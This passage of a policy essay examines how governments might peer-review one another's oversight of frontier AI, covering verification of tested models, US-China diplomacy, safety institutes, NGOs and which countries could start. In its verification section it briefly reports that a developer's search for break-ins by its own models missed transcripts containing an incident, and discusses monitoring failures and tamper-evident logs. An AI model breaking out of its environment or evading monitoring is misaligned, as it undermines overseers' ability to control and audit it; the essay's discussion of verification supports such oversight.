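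Roughly speaking, the first relies on people and institutions, the second on mathematics and the third on chips and data centres. "Our models are safe" is too vague for any of them. "The model we released is the one the institute tested" is precise enough, and there are several ways to check it:

- **Oversight.** An auditor visits the company and compares the test records with the release records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, so that employees can say whether their employer's claims are true.
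- **Proof.** The institute computes a digital fingerprint of the model it tests, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. The company later proves that the model it is running has the same fingerprint.
- **Infrastructure.** The chips, or monitoring devices attached to them, record which model the data centre is running.

Cryptographic proofs could also help reviewers check records that a company will not hand over. As Lawfare explains, cryptography can let one party run an agreed program on private data and show another party the result, with evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. A developer could show reviewers how many times its monitoring had failed in a year without revealing the logs.

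The number would be misleading if the logs were incomplete. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts that contained an incident, and even a flawless proof about the other transcripts would not have revealed it. The company would therefore need to keep records that it could not secretly change or omit. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can already produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

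Shih and colleagues say that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, including work that both countries can trust. A monitoring device made in one of them would probably not reassure the other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with AI institutes build the technical capacity for this together. A group of institutes that already reviewed one another's work could be a natural place to test the tools.

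Governments' consent to verification may be harder to get than the technology for it. War on the Rocks points to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification. Governments reviewing AI might similarly agree to check only the claims that are easy or harmless to prove. A host could then prove that it had tested the right model but refuse to discuss what happened when the model failed.

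Proof that a test took place also doesn't show whether the test was good. Specialists would have to discuss that, but could do so without exchanging results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous new capabilities would be among the most valuable outcomes of talks between the United States and China. A review could start with each institute explaining what its tests are meant to detect and what they have failed to catch.

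## Would states with frontier developers take part, and speak frankly?

Some of them probably would. Britain, the European Commission, and countries with smaller developers, such as France and Canada, have good reasons to discuss how they oversee frontier AI. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, seem willing to compare testing methods, but neither is likely to admit its weaknesses in front of the other.

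### The conditions that helped the EU reviews

EU governments had five advantages when they reviewed one another's social policies. Only one of them clearly exists for frontier AI.

| Condition | EU social policy | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed objectives | Broad aims that every government had accepted | A few shared phrases, but no agreement on regulation |
| A neutral organiser | The European Commission, with a hired contractor | No obvious candidate |
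| Repeated meetings | Several reviews a year | Frequent meetings of leaders and specialists |
| Many possible hosts | More than 20 governments | Two leading countries and a few others with developers |
| Low stakes between rivals | Little to lose by sharing a good idea | Export controls and fear of spying |

The American and Chinese leaders have begun to agree on wording. In September they settled on the term "super intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November without going into a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more substantial agreement, that humans should always take part in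 military decisions that use AI. The EU's objectives were also vague at first, so this is not a hopeless start.

Trump and Xi disagree about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their positions in Shenzhen, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump's promise not to allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Their disagreement does not rule out a peer review, because a review imposes no regulation. It would require only voluntary coordination, and Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), an opinion article on the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi, describes the United States as open to that.

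It is harder to see who would organise the reviews. The European Commission did not compete with the host governments, though it was not perfectly neutral. Britain became coordinator of the network of AI safety institutes in December 2025, as the UK government announced, but Britain is also a likely host. The American institute, which is part of NIST, participates partly to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). China has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), it has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and mainly aims to help developing countries build AI infrastructure and skills.

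Of the conditions, AI best satisfies the one for repeated meetings. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expected a fourth meeting in December. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that their governments had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Unofficial talks between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have lasted longer. They began in 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

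Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, with keeping those talks going. Experts there could explore a subject before their governments had settled on a position. A government unwilling to host a formal review might first let its experts discuss its policy in similar talks.

If a host must have one of the most advanced AI developers, every review would examine either the United States or China, and neither could treat it as routine. In the EU, officials who criticised a host had a reason to be fair, because they knew their own country might be next. AI reviews could restore some of that incentive by covering subjects that more countries share, such as how a government tests models or responds to an incident. France, Canada and South Korea could then host, and so could Kenya, which belongs to the network of institutes.

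### What officials would keep to themselves

American and Chinese officials have to assume that a rival could use what they reveal, whereas Denmark did not harm Britain by learning how the British counted rough sleepers. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported. DigiChina's *Forum* describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" from earlier in 2026. Beijing was also considering restrictions on exports of its own advanced models, according to press reports that Asia Society cites.

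Suppose a host country admits that its institute has no good test of whether a model can attack a power grid. An ally might offer one, but a rival would learn where the host was unprepared.

Before the network of institutes first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) listed information that institutes could share at very low risk, including how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, the software it uses and what it counts as an incident. Institutes might want to withhold details of a model's design and techniques for bringing out its full abilities, because others could use them to build more powerful systems.

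Test results fall in between. Sharing them would help other institutes, especially those without their own access to models. But Adan and colleagues point out that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would share the results. Some results, such as those on cyberattacks, also affect national security. A host could therefore speak quite freely about its laws and its institute, but much less freely about the institute's findings.

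Legal disputes can also make officials guarded, as Spain's review showed. The US government is already defending a lawsuit over its secret framework for testing models, so its lawyers would probably want to check anything officials planned to tell foreign visitors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that employees of the American testing centre now answer to the White House, and that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its specialists may have useful criticisms of American testing, but they are not in a strong position to voice them.

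### Could a review keep up?

The EU plans its social policy reviews a year at a time. If AI reviews followed the same calendar, a government that offered to host in September 2026 might not meet its reviewers until December 2027. If the report then took as long as the one on the Riga meeting, it would come out in March 2028, about 18 months after the offer.

Britain's AI Security Institute recently compared the cyber abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. At that pace, the abilities that worried the host in September 2026 would have been available to anyone for about a year by the time the report appeared.

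Policies can change even faster. An American host country paper written just before the executive order of 2 June 2026 would have been out of date within five weeks.

Two or three governments could avoid most of this delay by arranging a meeting themselves instead of waiting for a yearly calendar. The host could write its paper as of a fixed date and add a page of changes the week before the meeting. Reviewers could also focus on questions that still matter after a new model is released, such as who decides whether a model needs more testing and how long that decision takes. A return visit after six months would show whether the answers had changed.

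Faster reviews would leave less time to prepare, and the peer countries' papers were already a weakness of the EU reviews. That would make it even more important to keep the same experts from one review to the next.

### Why a government might still host

EU governments volunteered for peer review to win approval, get advice or teach others, and sometimes to settle arguments at home. The four possible motives for hosting an AI review partly overlap with these.

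#### Advice before a law

This is probably the best motive for a frank discussion, because a government with no finished policy has little to defend. Slovakia was in this position when it hosted its review of impact assessment.

Several governments are now considering whether independent organisations should check AI models. Fathom, an American nonprofit that campaigns for such checks, commissioned more than 50 interviews about the idea in early 2026. Its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) covers Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and reports that countries are trying different approaches. All six are represented in the network of institutes. One of them could draft its rules for licensing the organisations that check models, and ask the others to look for weaknesses before parliament votes.

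#### Legitimacy

Norwegian officials were pleased when visitors confirmed that their programme was on the right track. A government whose oversight of AI depends on voluntary agreements might want such approval even more, since it cannot point to a law. Britain and the US federal government both fit this description, but the US government is unlikely to seek foreign approval of a framework that it keeps secret.

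#### Reassurance

EU reviews offer little precedent for this, because policies such as Sweden's care for older people gave other countries no reason for fear. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described reassurance as a purpose of the dialogue with China, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

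A review could help each government understand how the other makes decisions. If China knew which American agency tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and why, it might be less likely to mistake a safety test for preparations to attack. But a government that distrusts the host will discount the host's presentation. It would want to check the most important claims, and a two-day discussion gives it very little opportunity to do so.

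#### Influence on standards

Britain presented Sure Start to its visitors as an example to learn from. A government has more to gain from teaching others in AI, because countries have not yet agreed on how to test frontier models. The network does not set standards itself, but Adan and colleagues expected that consensus among its members could inform formal standards.

The United States has already had some success with this. Its centre hosted a network meeting on automated tests of AI in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts. For this reason, even an American administration that dislikes regulation might host a review of a testing method. It would probably present the method's strengths, though, and leave visitors to bring up its failures.

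### Who could do the reviewing?

Most peer countries would have no frontier developer, but their officials could still ask good questions as users of the technology. If a model turned out to be dangerous after hospitals in ten countries had started using it, those countries would want to know when the host learned of the problem and whom it told. However, EU reviews worked badly when most visitors came from one kind of welfare system and the host from another. A meeting between one country with leading developers and seven without any could turn into a lecture.

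#### The institutes

The AI safety institutes have more of the necessary skill than one might expect from their countries' AI industries. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The United States is the only current member of the network not listed as taking part. The exercise shows that specialists outside the two leading countries can design and run tests together, though testing a model in Swahili is quite different from testing whether it can hack into a bank's systems.

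Reviews would take up little of the institutes' time overall. If each of the network's ten members hosted one every two years, there would be five reviews a year. If four visiting specialists spent three weeks on each, that would be 60 person-weeks a year, or less than one and a half full-time jobs across the network. But every host would want the same few people, and the American centre, which ABC News calls "tiny", has few to spare.

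Institutes also depend on the companies they test. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that critics already thought some institutes were too close to AI companies. The British institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and most of the models it needs come from American developers. If the institute reviewed American policy, it might hesitate to say that the US government was too lenient with companies whose next models it hoped to test. Mixed teams would reduce this problem, for example a Japanese testing specialist, a Kenyan regulator and an academic whom no company pays.

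#### NGOs

To be useful, an NGO would need technical skill, independence from developers and permission to speak, and few have all three. METR has the skill, but its ties to the companies make its independence questionable. It may also have agreed with a company to keep secret the information reviewers need. Fathom takes no money from corporations, including AI companies, but it works on AI governance, so it could judge the design of a law better than the quality of a cyber test. It would also have its own policy to promote.

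Part of the problem is who pays the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on" tests by the companies or by assessors the companies have chosen. This is too strong, because government institutes test models too. But the clearinghouse the federation proposes, which would accredit and fund independent evaluators, could also help peer reviews. Organisers could choose a reviewer from the evaluators it accredits, and no developer would pay for the reviewer's time.

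The organisers of the EU reviews routinely invited NGO networks, but there is no such custom yet in AI. UK AISI reported that civil society organisations and industry leaders joined the network's members in Seoul in 2026, but attending a technical gathering does not give them a right to question a government about its policy. That right would be hardest to secure in China, where independent groups have much less freedom to criticise officials. NGOs from other countries could take part in a Chinese review, though they would know less about how the policy works in practice.

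### Which countries should start?

A small group of like-minded states could start soonest. Members of the network already know one another, and some have tested models together. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for national security tests only if their countries already exchange intelligence. In such a group, a host could admit that a test had failed without a rival finding out.

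One drawback is that the group would leave out China. Its members could improve their own policies and still know little about the oversight of Chinese models that their citizens can download. Other countries might also ignore the results. The Next Web (2026) reported that the G7 had not consulted the Global South on its "trusted partner" framework for AI, while China was working through the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. A review by the same few rich countries would also draw complaints that it had not consulted the Global South.

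A wider group that included China would cover both leading countries. The US and Chinese governments already expect to discuss testing before release, so they are not avoiding the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical best practices that neither side has to negotiate. They would limit it to shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI, and exclude export controls and access to American models. They also want each delegation to include technical experts as well as senior officials, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

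But including China could make everyone else more guarded. British officials who would tell their American colleagues about a failed test might not mention it with Chinese officials in the room, and the Chinese officials would be just as wary. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose avoids much of this problem by staying narrow, but it would also leave out most of what a peer review is for, because neither government would have to explain whether its own policy works.

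As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggest letting Chinese universities, research groups or prominent individuals join the network as associates or observers. They could attend sessions on published testing methods and leave before the host discussed its failures. This might build trust over time, but observers who never host can ask questions without having to answer any.

Countries that mainly use AI could also go first. They have fewer secrets, and there are enough of them to take turns hosting and reviewing, as EU members did. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding recommend starting international cooperation in areas such as health care, farming and education, where security matters less. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed about US-China trade, made a similar point about farm products. Starting with relatively easy subjects produces results, which can help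 build trust for harder ones.

The evidence for this approach is thin. Turobov and colleagues based their recommendations on 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, none later than March 2024. These documents show what organisations are willing to write, which is a poor guide to what rival governments will do. The list of promising areas also includes cybersecurity, where frontier models now cause some of the greatest concern.

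More importantly, reviewers could spend years on AI in schools and hospitals without learning how to examine a government that oversees a frontier developer. To avoid this, the countries that use AI would have to choose subjects closer to the frontier. For example, they could review how each country decides whether a new foreign model is safe enough for its power companies, and what it would do if the developer refused to answer questions. They would at least learn what information they all lack, and could ask the American and Chinese governments for it together.
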